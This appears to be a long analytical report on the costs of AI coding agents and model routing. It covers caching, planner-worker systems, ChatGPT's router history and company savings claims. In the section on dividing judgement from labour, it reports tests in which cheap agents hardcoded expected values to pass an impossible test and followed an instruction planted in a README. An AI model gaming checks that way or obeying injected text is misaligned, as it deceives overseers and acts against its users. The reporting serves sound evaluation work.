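The amount of old text a model rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 400 of them written by the model. The conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model rereads 2.45 million tokens of old text in the process. Opus 5 charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The job costs $0.40 for new input, $0.50 for output and $1.23 for rereading at the cached rate, or $2.13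 in all.

Real bills look similar. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, breaks down the cost of an average task on its FrontierCode test in *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026). With Opus 5, the task cost $3.51, including $2.31 for cached text.

Rereading's share of the bill depends on what the provider charges for it. Fable 5.1 came with a cached rate of $0.25 per million tokens, a quarter of the standard one. That change alone cut the cost of a task from $4.99 to $2.68, and rereading fell from 62% of the bill to 29%. Fable 5.1 cost less per task than Opus 5 even though its output price was twice as high, partly because it also used a third fewer tokens. A price cut like this may give a company much of the saving it sought by building a complicated system to avoid rereading.

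### Losing the discount when the model changes

Prompt caching lets a provider store the result of processing a long text and reuse it if the same text arrives again. Most caches expire after about five minutes, and a cache works only for the model that created it, so a different model has to process the conversation as new input.

Suppose Opus 5 has built up a conversation of 100,000 tokens, and each of the next steps needs 1,000 tokens of output. Each step costs 7.5 cents with Opus, 5 for rereading the cached conversation and 2.5 for writing. Sonnet 5.5 has lower list prices, but its first step costs 21 cents because it must read the whole conversation uncached for 20 cents. If Sonnet's cached text costs a tenth of its normal input price, as it does with Opus 5, each later step costs 3 cents, and the switch breaks even on the fourth step. If the work then returns to Opus after its cache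 has expired, rereading the conversation costs 50 cents, and Sonnet would have to do about 14 steps to make the round trip worthwhile.

Reading 100,000 tokens afresh with Haiku 5.5 costs 1 cent, which is less than rereading them from the cache with Opus 5. Losing the cache therefore matters mainly when switching between neighbouring tiers or back up to a more expensive model.

Cutting down the conversation can also raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text returned by an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

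The opening request mostly doesn't show how demanding a job will be, so a company can't reliably avoid all this by picking one model at the start and keeping it. Bai and colleagues compared models' token use with experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a person to fix, and found only a weak relationship. Of the bugs that experts expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average bug they expected to take under 15 minutes. When the models could inspect the code and predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the estimates were consistently too low. Even on the same bug, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

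*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports more hopeful findings, that a cheap trial run can help predict the cost of a new task and that describing some tasks more carefully reduces the tokens an agent spends on them. But the founder of the routing company Martian, quoted in 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, also thinks that the first prompt is a poor guide to the best model, even for sophisticated routers.

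The agent's behaviour during a job is a better guide to when to escalate. Bai and colleagues found that a model's more expensive runs were barely more accurate than its cheap ones, and that in the expensive runs the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A system could treat that repetition as a signal to switch to a more expensive model.

### A strong planner with a cheap worker

In June 2026, Cognition launched Devin Fusion, a system that splits a job between models. *Devin Fusion* (Kira, 2026), an article for a company that sells customer-support agents, describes the design. A main agent on a frontier model makes the plan, resolves ambiguities and does the final review. A cheaper "sidekick" explores the code, makes the edits, writes tests and fixes small faults. Each agent keeps its own conversation in its own cache, so neither model has to read the other's history when one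 hands work to the other.

Fusion can also reassign work during a job. Small classifiers monitor the sidekick and return a task to the main agent if the sidekick is struggling. The system can replace a model altogether when it summarises a conversation to shorten it. Any model would have to read the new summary at full price, so switching then costs nothing extra.

Cognition's headline claim was a 35% lower cost at the same quality. These are the figures behind it, from FrontierCode:

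| Configuration | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion with Fable 5 | 57.6 | $3.00 |
| Fable 5 alone | 57.0 | $5.12 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 48.8 | $3.24 |
| Fusion without Fable 5 | 47.9 | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 44.8 | $3.64 |

The 35% is the saving against GPT-5.5, which scored three points lower than Fusion. The saving is 27% against Opus 4.8, which scored a point higher than Fusion. With Fable 5 as the main agent, Fusion matched Fable 5 alone for 41% less. Some news reports said Fusion had matched Fable 5 for 35% less, which seems to combine two comparisons. In August, Cognition reported a larger saving with Fable 5.1, $1.43 a task against $2.68 at nearly the same score.

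All these are a vendor's figures on its own test, but Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) gives them some outside support. Devin Fusion, with Opus 5.5 as the main agent and GPT-6 Luna as the sidekick, scored 62 on an index of three coding tests and cost $8.00 a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about the same using only Opus 5.5 and cost $11.42 a task. Devin Fusion was therefore 30% cheaper, close to Cognition's figure. But it had no advantage on FrontierCode, one of the three tests, where it scored 54 to Claude Code's 56.

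Kira reports that Cognition published some individual results, which are more useful than the average because the jobs were so different. Using the sidekick to modernise an old JavaScript file cut the cost by 62% with no loss of quality, and removing an outdated library from a large program was 32% cheaper. But on a difficult feature for a website's user interface, the score fell from 54 to 27. Cognition concluded that delegation backfires "when the judgment is the deliverable".

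The sidekick can also improve without a change in the design. In October, Cognition added Haiku 5.5 to the models that can serve as the sidekick, after it scored higher than Sonnet 5 on FrontierCode at about an eighth of the cost per task.

### Advisers and reviewers

According to Kira, Cognition rejected a version of Anthropic's "advisor strategy", in which the cheap model consults the strong one, because this loses the savings from caching. The strong model isn't part of the conversation, so the cheap model has to send it the whole conversation at full price with each question.

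On the 50-step job above, one consultation halfway through would send Opus 5 about 50,000 tokens and cost about 26 cents, including a short answer. Eight consultations like that would cost as much as having Opus do the whole job. The cheap model could send a summary instead, for a cent or two, but the advice would then depend on the quality of the summary, and a model that has misunderstood the problem will probably summarise it badly. An adviser therefore suits jobs that need only one or two decisions, such as approving a plan before the work begins.

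GitHub (2026) released Copilot Fusion on 28 October so that programmers don't have to choose a model. Franzen (2026) describes its three modes in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*. It can send a request to a single model, or run a cascade from a cheap model to a stronger one. The third mode is a reviewer pattern called "critique", in which one model drafts an answer, another reviews it, and the first revises it.

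At its highest setting, Copilot Fusion scored 60 in Artificial Analysis's tests, two points below Claude Code with Opus 5.5. It cost $5.59 a task, about half as much as Claude Code, and used half as many tokens, so the saving didn't come only from cheaper models. Copilot Fusion led the test of command-line tasks with 71 but trailed Claude Code on FrontierCode, 51 to 56.

The gap in cost had widened by early December, when 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026) reported that Copilot Fusion scored 60 on a revised version of the index at $4.13 a task. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 cost $12.61 a task. The best configurations from Google and Anthropic scored 59 and 58. The index has only 322 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, so a lead of one or two points could easily be luck, but the threefold difference in cost is too large for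 that. GitHub's figure of up to 77% is the largest saving it saw in a different test that it ran itself.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting the work, because Copilot, Devin and Claude Code are different harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop, manages the conversation and supplies the tools). *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a finding that the cost of a finished feature varies about 2.5-fold between harnesses using the same model. A difference that large could account for most of Copilot Fusion's saving and all of Devin's. A better test would run the same harness with and without the second model. Cognition's June and August figures probably come closer to that, but unlike the others, they weren't independently tested.

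Copilot Fusion also looks better because it is compared with Opus 5.5 at its "Max" setting, which is an expensive way to get a high score. Cognition's own results in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) show that GPT-6.1 Sol gives particularly good value by itself. The relevant comparison is with the best single model a customer could buy for $4 or $5 a task.

### Dividing judgement from labour

Cognition's mixed results leave open how to tell which steps to hand over. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) proposes a rule that separates judgement, which is deciding what is correct, from labour, which is carrying out something already specified. If nobody can write the acceptance check before a step runs, the step is judgement and goes to the frontier model. Labour goes to the cheapest tier that passes the check.

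Mane, a software engineer, has run personal workloads on three tiers of models since August 2026, and Mane's account covers only this setup. A frontier model plans, reviews and writes the summaries that people act on. A rented open-weight model reads large codebases and condenses them. A 27-billion-parameter model on a small desktop computer makes changes that someone has already described, writes tests and applies the same fix to many files. The desktop model handles most of the tokens, but the paid models account for most of the spending.

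The local model came close to a frontier model at making changes that Mane had already written down. Mane gives no scores for this comparison, so it is an informed impression. On the same computer, the local model ran about ten times faster with the best of three software setups than with the worst.

The model was much worse at checking its own work. Mane built a task that couldn't succeed, so an honest agent would have reported a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. In a separate trial, Mane planted a harmless instruction in a project's README file. The agent followed it 16 times out of 20, though it didn't come from the user.

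The impossible task also exposes a weakness in Mane's rule. The acceptance check existed before the step ran, so the rule would have classed the step as labour, but the cheap model passed the check without doing the work. If the worker can see a check and pass it by a trick, something more is needed, such as hidden tests or a reviewer who reads the code. Mane does require a separate reviewer. Whoever wrote the specification checks the result and returns a verdict of pass, fail or escalate. Disputes the reviewer can't settle go up a tier so that they don't continue indefinitely.

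A step that looks mechanical can also turn out to need judgment. Mane's example is an instruction to "update the config to match", which is simple until two settings disagree and someone has to know which one was intended. The cheap model confidently picks one, and every later step relies on it. This kind of mistake may do the most harm in a divided job, because nothing fails when the model makes it.

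### Fitting the instructions to the cheap model

Better instructions can sometimes prevent a cheaper model from failing where a frontier model succeeds. Nambiar (2026) tested this idea on banking tasks in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, published on O'Reilly's website in December. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because different models can fail in different ways with the same prompt. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success at three budget settings, using tasks kept out of the tuning.

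The main result was frontier-level success at 7% of the inference cost, a 14-fold saving. No router in LLMRouterBench came close to that saving at equal quality, but Li and colleagues used the models unmodified. By the 1/f rule, a 14-fold saving means that at most 7% of the job, measured by cost, went to the expensive model.

Nambiar's figure leaves out developer time. If an engineer charging $100 an hour needed a week to adapt the instructions, the work would cost $4,000. The method saves 93 cents on a task that costs $1 with the frontier model, so the company would need about 4,300 tasks to recover that cost. A bank's main enquiry line would easily reach that number, but a job that runs twice a month would take far too long. The method also needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with the right outcomes, but a bank may learn about a wrong answer only when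 a customer complains.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) similarly reports that, across a range of routine business tasks, small models matched frontier ones at 90% lower cost once another AI agent had adapted the harness to them. This works because the tasks in a batch share most of their difficulty. If every refund request depends on the same awkward rule, an engineer can explain the rule once in the instructions or build it into a tool, and the small model no longer has to work it out. This supports the NVIDIA researchers' case for small models in agents, but only for work that repeats.

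Splitting a job into smaller pieces seems to help weak models less than strong ones. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, tested a system that decides whether one agent should do a task or several should share it. Sharing the work added 7.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters but only 3.6% for one with 1.5 billion. Shortening and simplifying the instructions helped small models more, adding 11.2% for the smallest and 2.4% for the largest. One likely reason weak models gain less from splitting is that they also have to divide the job and put the pieces back together. This is an argument for giving those parts to a strong model, as Cognition does.

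### How errors add up over fifty steps

If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it gets through n steps without an error with probability p^n, provided that errors are independent and nobody repairs them. Over 50 steps, a model that is right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of its jobs correctly, and one that is right 97% of the time finishes about 22%. To finish 90% of jobs correctly, a model would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

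Checks between steps change this a lot. If someone repairs every error the checks catch, only the missed errors accumulate. The table shows the share of 50-step jobs that end up correct.

| Success at each step | No checks | Checks catch half of errors | Checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 97% | 22% | 47% | 86% |

The weaker model with good checks does better than the stronger model without them. At 97% accuracy per step, a 50-step job contains only 1.5 errors on average, so a company can afford to have a frontier model fix them.

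The timing of the checks matters as well as their quality. If a company tests only the finished job and starts again after each failure, the 97% model needs an average of 4.6 complete runs per success, against 1.7 for the 99% model. The weaker model is then cheaper only if a run costs less than 36% as much as a run of the stronger one. With a perfect check after every ten steps, the company repeats only the failed stretch, and the weaker model needs the equivalent of about 1.4 complete runs. These figures are optimistic because, as Huang found with repeated coding attempts, a retry often fails for the same reason as the first try.

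Errors aren't independent, so the result can be better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose a model never fails at a step on half of its jobs and succeeds at 94% of steps on the other half. Its average is still 97%, but it finishes 52% of jobs correctly because its errors cluster in the same jobs. Agents also catch some of their own mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that about a sixth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's steps were for testing and verification. But one wrong decision early on, such as choosing the wrong setting, can spoil every later step even if the model carries out each of them perfectly.

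### What the reviewer reads

Mane calls the cost of having a strong model check the work the "verification tax." If the frontier model has to read everything the cheap model read, the company has moved those tokens to the reviewer and saved none.

The cost of the 50-step job depends heavily on what the reviewer reads. In the table, Haiku 5.5 does the work for about 4 cents and Opus 5 reviews it. The figures assume that Haiku takes as many steps as Opus would and that its cached text costs a tenth of its normal input price.

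| Arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Opus does the whole job | $2.13 |
| Opus reads the specification and the finished change (10,000 tokens) | $0.12 |
| Opus reads the whole conversation once, at the end | $0.57 |
| Opus rereads the conversation after every step, from its cache | $1.89 |
| Opus rereads it after every step, with the cache expired each time | $12.92 |

Checking every step with a strong model that rereads everything saves only 11%, before counting repairs. If the steps are so slow that the cache expires between them, supervising costs six times as much as doing the job. Checking every step therefore makes sense mainly when an ordinary program, such as a set of tests, can do it at almost no cost.

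*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an analysis of ChatDev, a system in which several agents build a program together. When ChatDev ran on GPT-5, the code-review phase used 59.4% of the tokens. If a more expensive model did the code review and a cheap one did everything else, most of the tokens would be billed at the higher price.

Mane's answer is to have the reviewer read only the specification and the change. A change to a program is much shorter than the material someone had to read to make it, which explains the low cost in the second row of the table. The reviewer would also probably notice an expected value written straight into the code, since it appears in the change.

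But a short review can miss mistakes that aren't visible in the change itself. If the cheap model chose the wrong one of two plausible settings, only someone who knows which setting the customer wanted can see the mistake. The quality of the review therefore depends on how much the planner wrote down beforehand. The cheap model's results may also depend on this in jobs like Cognition's website feature, where most of the difficulty lies in decisions that nobody can specify in advance.

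A company can watch for this without reading every conversation. Mane recommends recording, for each tier, the tokens used, the cost and the share of output that reviewers accept without changes. That share should fall when a model update or longer conversations make the cheap tier slightly worse, even though no error message appears. It won't fall if the reviewers miss the faults, so an occasional full review of a few randomly chosen jobs is probably worth the 50 cents per job.

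## What happened when ChatGPT chose the model for its users

So far, the people dividing work between models have mostly been the people paying for it. In the largest public case of routing, OpenAI chose the model for its users. In August 2025 it put a router in front of everyone who used ChatGPT, and over the next thirteen months it removed the router, first for free users and then for individual subscribers.

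### The launch and the protest

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT subscribers picked a model from a list that included 4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced it with a router that read each message and sent it either to a fast model or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Subscribers could still pick the reasoning model themselves, but free users got whatever the router chose.

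Users began protesting within days. OpenAI had withdrawn the older models without notice, so conversations started with 4o reopened in GPT-5, as Willison (2025) noted. Some users objected because they had come to treat a particular model as a friend or therapist. Others found the routing opaque and unreliable. "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken," the founder of a sales software company told Goldman. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that some users suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI had also sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests, which made the suspicion easier to believe. The company said it had fixed faults in the routing.

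OpenAI gave way quickly. On 12 August it added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", brought 4o back for all paying users and set the reasoning allowance at 3,000 messages a week, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). By October, ChatGPT would also name the active model when asked.

It's hard to tell how much of the anger was about routing. OpenAI had changed the models, the usage limits and the tone of the answers in the same week, and the router had faults. Users who missed 4o's personality would have been unhappy even if the router had worked perfectly. Three days after OpenAI restored manual model selection, it made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved.

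### A router that raised the bill

Most of the routers in earlier sections move requests away from an expensive model. ChatGPT's router mostly moved requests toward one, because few people had been using reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats figures that Altman posted shortly after the launch. Use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

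If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one and the percentages apply to messages, the formula for two tiers implies that changes of that size would raise the average cost of a free message by about half, from 1.1 to 1.6 units, and almost double the average cost of a Plus message. The true increase could be smaller, since Altman's figures may count people who used a reasoning model at least once, even if most of their messages still went to the fast one.

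On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router, which switched between models automatically, for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they chose reasoning from a menu. WIRED spotted the change in the release notes. According to The Decoder's account of WIRED's report, a person familiar with the matter said the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back when the technology improved.

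Gizmodo read the same change as cost-cutting. Both explanations fit, since sending fewer questions to the reasoning model makes answers faster and cheaper. OpenAI's later decisions don't show which is right either. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time on two of its settings, saying that users preferred faster responses, but doing so would also have saved money.

The evidence that daily use fell is weak because it comes from one unnamed source, who gave no number and no comparison group. OpenAI could have compared users who had the router with similar users who didn't, but it hasn't published such a test. Even a well-measured fall would be evidence only about this router, with its waiting times and mostly non-paying users. OpenAI kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers for another nine months, which suggests that it didn't regard the whole idea as a failure.

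### Why someone might prefer the weaker answer

A router that considers only the difficulty of a question can pick the more accurate model when a faster one would serve the user better. Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents to a user who values their time at $10 an hour. A fast model answers in six seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a reasoning model takes two minutes and is right 95% of the time. Waiting costs the user about 2 cents with the fast model and 33 cents with the reasoning model. After subtracting that cost, one try is worth about 14 cents with the fast model and minus 14 cents with the reasoning model.

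If the user gets only one try, the reasoning model becomes the better choice when a correct answer is worth more than about $2.10. If the user can spot a wrong answer and ask again, the fast model is better at any value, because a second answer takes only a few seconds more. Preferring speed is therefore reasonable when mistakes are obvious, as with a recipe or a rephrased email, but much less so for a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer may look just like a right one.

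Daily use is a poor guide to such cases. People notice a two-minute wait but may never find out that an answer was wrong, so a company that judges its router by how often people return will tend to favour speed. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught users that a slow answer is often better. That might have helped some of them, but many chatbot questions would gain little from two minutes of thought.

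Use of reasoning was low before August 2025, but the cause is unclear. Free users who never chose it may have disliked waiting, or they may not have known it was there, because many users don't know that ChatGPT offers models of different ability.

### How ChatGPT chooses now

OpenAI gradually gave the choice back to users. In September 2025 it gave subscribers a control for how long GPT-5 should think. In March 2026 it moved automatic switching into a settings menu, and on 14 September it retired the feature for Plus and Pro. Those subscribers now choose "Instant", "Medium" or "High", with two higher levels on the more expensive plans. OpenAI told customers in October that typing "think harder" would not change the level. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

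Free and Go users get Luna, the small model, and a "Think" button that gives the same model more time. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-6 Luna reached these users in October, but the help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in late November. Business plan customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking time automatically.

ChatGPT still does some routing under other names. When subscribers use up their allowance for one model, it moves them to another. Since April 2026, a feature called "Fast answers" has also responded more quickly to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready and the question doesn't call for a personal one. The feature works like a router for only the easiest requests, and users can switch it off.

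Better models have also weakened the case for switching between models. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that one model, Sol, would give Plus and Pro users both quick and slow answers. In its own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with the previous fast model, and 62% less common with Luna. If that test is representative, free users lose little by getting Luna, the smaller model. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, which shortens the wait that people disliked.

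Users who choose a setting manually don't always get what they chose. When OpenAI shortened thinking times in January 2026, it accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. Subscribers who used that setting got less thinking time than before for almost four weeks, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

### A model of the provider and the user

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this situation as a game between one provider and one user. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, and the user pays a flat subscription. The provider pays for the computing, and the user has to wait for answers. If an answer fails, the user can ask again or give up. Giving up also hurts the provider, because a disappointed user may cancel.

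The provider first commits to a policy that sets which model gets the task and the probability of escalating to the reasoning model after a failure. The user sees this policy and decides whether to keep trying. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

For each model, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, c the provider's computing cost per attempt, and t the cost to the user of waiting for it. Let V be the value of the finished task to the user and P the provider's expected loss when the user gives up. The reasoning model has the higher p, c and t. One attempt is worth

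V × p − t

to the user. If this is positive, the model is worth waiting for, and a user who has only that model keeps asking until it succeeds. If it is negative, the user gives up after the first failure.

The provider's cheapest policy then depends on which models are worth the wait.

| Worth waiting for | What the user does after a failure | Cheapest policy for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Asks again | Always use the model with the lower c / p |
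| Neither model | Gives up | Use the standard model unless P is above a threshold |
| Only the reasoning model | Stays if escalation is likely enough | Depends on P and on c / p |
| Only the standard model | Stays if escalation is unlikely enough | Usually the standard model, with no escalation |

The quantity c / p is the cost per success. When both models are worth the wait, P drops out, because nobody leaves. When neither is, the threshold for P is

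(c of reasoning − c of standard) / (p of reasoning − p of standard)

This is the break-even loss from the arithmetic of wrong answers, with the provider's loss in place of the user's. The last row may describe many of ChatGPT's free users in 2025. If so, OpenAI's December change was the better choice by this calculation, as long as the standard model's cost per success is lower than both P and the reasoning model's cost per success. The same route is then best for both the user and the provider.

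### When their interests diverge

If both models are worth waiting for, the provider prefers the one with the lowest computing cost per success, and the user prefers the one with the lowest waiting cost per success, t / p. They prefer different models whenever these two measures rank the models differently. In this example, the task is worth 50 cents to the user.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
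|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 25% | 80% |
| Computing cost per attempt | 1 cent | 8 cents |
| Waiting cost per attempt | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Computing cost per success | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| Waiting cost per success | 20 cents | 12.5 cents |

The provider saves 6 cents by using the standard model, but the user needs four attempts on average instead of 1.25 and loses 7.5 cents. Together they are 1.5 cents worse off, though the provider's accounts show only the saving.

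If the value of the task drops to 15 cents, only the reasoning model is worth the wait. By Mahmood's formula, the user will persist with the standard model only if at least a third of its failures lead to escalation. If losing the user would cost the provider more than 8 cents, its cheapest policy is to escalate exactly a third of them, which costs 7 cents a task, compared with 10 cents for starting with the reasoning model. The user then stays but is no better off than if they had given up after one failure. If losing the user would cost less than 8 cents, the provider never escalates and lets the user leave.

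Mahmood also shows when a provider gains by making its service slower. On a flat subscription, every extra attempt costs the provider money and brings in no revenue. If P, the provider's cost of losing the user, is no higher than the cheaper model's cost per success, the provider saves money by making both models so slow that the user gives up after one failure. In the 50-cent example, that threshold is 4 cents. If P is only 1 cent, the delay cuts the provider's cost per task from 4 cents to 1.75 cents, and the user goes from a gain of 30 cents to a small loss.

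Mahmood suggests that the incentive to slow answers deliberately disappears if users readily cancel, if the provider guarantees a level of service, or if users can choose the model themselves. OpenAI gave users that choice in August 2025, for other reasons. Its record contains no evidence that it slowed answers deliberately. It cut thinking time, which made answers quicker, and limited heavy use with weekly allowances, which Mahmood's model does not include.

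### The assumptions that carry the result

Mahmood finds that cascades are rarely the provider's best policy, which seems to conflict with the tests in which cascades saved money. The difference comes mostly from Mahmood's assumption that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. The provider then learns nothing from a failure, so if the standard model was the best choice for the first attempt, it's still the best choice for the second.

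A failed attempt suggests that a task is hard, so a retry is less likely to succeed. In Huang's example, half of the tasks are easy for the standard model and half are hard. A second attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time, which raises the cost per success from 2 units to 5.6. A reasoning model that costs 4 units per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, even on tasks the standard model has failed, has a cost per success of 4.4, so the provider should start with the standard model and escalate after the first failure. A retry can also be more likely to succeed than the first attempt, because the user's follow-up message may contain the hint the model needed.

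The model also assumes that the user knows the policy and both success rates. ChatGPT may show which model is active, but not how likely it is to escalate, so users have to act on their beliefs about the routing, as Mahmood acknowledges. A provider could lower quality for some time before anyone responded, or lose customers over a reduction it hadn't made. The suspicions of August 2025 show how quickly people form beliefs about routing without this information.

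Two simplifications probably exaggerate the harm from slowing the service. Every user in the model makes at least one attempt, even when it isn't worth the wait, but a real user might stop asking or move to a competitor. Mahmood also treats V as fixed, though it varies from task to task. When using a language model to help with the paper, Mahmood kept going for two to ten further prompts when sketching proofs but was less patient with some other tasks. A router that estimated how much a task mattered to the user, as well as how hard it was, would serve both users and the provider better, and Mahmood recommends building one.

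### Who pays for the mistake

A company that routes its own requests bears all the consequences. If its cheap model gets an invoice wrong, the company pays to correct it, and if the strong model is slow, its own staff wait. It may measure those consequences badly, but it has no reason to ignore them.

A subscription provider counts only the part of a failure's cost that it bears itself. In the earlier example, a strong model was worth its extra 24 cents a task when a failure cost more than $12. Suppose a wrong answer costs a subscriber $50 and makes them 0.1% more likely to cancel a $20-a-month plan that would otherwise have run for another year. The provider's expected loss from that answer is 24 cents, well below $12, so it would use the cheap model even though the subscriber would want the strong one.

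The two cases can overlap. A shop that routes its support messages pays for a mistaken refund, but its customers do the waiting and bear some of the harm from bad advice, so it shares some of OpenAI's incentives. A company that buys a routed service at a flat price is in the position of a ChatGPT subscriber. If it pays by the token instead, the seller may earn more from every failed attempt, which would tempt it to send too much work to expensive models or to tolerate retries. In either case, the buyer can protect itself by running a sample of its own requests through a fixed model and comparing the results.

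## Company accounts, usage records and surveys

Unlike ChatGPT subscribers, companies that pay for AI by the token have a reason to ask whether a cheaper model would be good enough. In early 2026, few companies were asking this, but by the summer many were trying to cut their bills. Some have since published how much they saved, but much less about how the quality of the work changed.

### From using more to paying less

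"Tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible and treating high use as the mark of a good employee, was fashionable in the spring. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. The fashion faded as costs rose without a similar rise in productivity, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report from July. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told O'Brien that token costs at many large clients had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month, which no manager had planned for.

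Part of the shock came from a change in billing. *Jeftiniji AI je bolji* (PC Press, 2026) reports that AI firms had moved customers from flat subscriptions to per-token charges, and that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by early July. Under a flat subscription, a company pays nothing extra when an employee asks the best model to write an email, but under per-token billing the habit becomes expensive. Wang said many users defaulted to Opus for everything, "including generating emails".

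CNBC reported in July that companies were choosing models by task, cost and control instead of benchmark rank. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026), which retells that report, describes the new rule as choosing "the cheapest model that clears the quality bar". Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, described much the same policy in Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). The rule is sensible, but a company can follow it only if it has a way to check whether a model's output is good enough, and most of the published accounts don't mention one.

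Companies also talked about model routing more than they used it. Hong reports in *Companies tighten AI budgets as model routing gains traction* that Arvind Jain, the chief executive of Glean, which sells AI software to companies, estimated in June that about 95% of enterprise AI use still ran on the most expensive frontier models. The estimate is Jain's own and has no published method.

### What companies say they saved

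The most widely circulated figures come from AT&T, Palantir, McCarthy Building and Cursor. Mark Austin, a vice president at AT&T, gave its figures to The Information, and PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) repeated them. 潘 repeats figures from Palantir, which sells a routing tool called Evolve, and from McCarthy Building, a construction company that uses it. 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026) repeats The Wall Street Journal's report of a test by Cursor, a coding company.

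| Company | Reported saving | What the figure measures | Who supplied it | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Up to 56% | Cost of coding and some other advanced tasks | AT&T | Down 2% |
| McCarthy Building | 60% | Tokens used in a quarter, against a year earlier | McCarthy, a customer of Palantir | No figure |
| Palantir | 97% | Computing cost in one case, after a switch from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Nano | Palantir, which sells the tool | No figure |
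| Cursor | About 87% | Cost of building one web browser with Cursor's Composer model and Opus 4.8, against GPT-5.5 alone | Cursor, which sells Composer | No figure |

AT&T's account is the most informative because it is the only one with a number for quality, a 2% decline. Its routers, from the company LiteLLM, estimate how complex an employee's request is and decide whether a cheaper model can handle it. Suppose the 2% decline means two more failures in every hundred tasks. If a coding task costs $5 on the expensive model, the 56% saving is worth $2.80, and switching saves money as long as a failure costs less than $140 on average. For a query that costs 5 cents, the threshold is $1.40. The same percentages could therefore save money on long coding jobs and lose money on short questions whose answers staff act on.

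The 56% saving is also AT&T's best result. If the tasks with that saving made up half of the company's bill, the whole bill would fall by 28%. That would be close to the savings from routing that companies report in Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), which are double-digit percentages and in some cases up to 30%. It would also be close to the 31.7% that the best router saved in *LLMRouterBench*, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

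McCarthy's 60% figure measures tokens, and sending a request to a cheaper model doesn't by itself reduce tokens, only their price. Evolve also rewrites prompts to suit each model and stops software from sending duplicate requests, which 潘 describes as a common cause of overcharging. Both changes cut tokens, and a company could make them while keeping every request on a frontier model. McCarthy's result is probably better evidence that its prompts were wasteful than that its models were too strong. The account also omits how much work McCarthy did with AI in either quarter.

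Palantir's 97% saving is from a single case in which it replaced one model with another, which is not routing in the strict sense. By the formula for two tiers, a saving that large requires the old arrangement to cost about 33 times as much as the new one. If the two models' prices differed by less than that, the rest of the saving must have come from shorter prompts or fewer calls.

In Cursor's test, the browser cost slightly over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 and $1,339 with the two-model team. The published comparison includes only these two arrangements. A run with Opus 4.8 alone would have isolated the effect of splitting the work.

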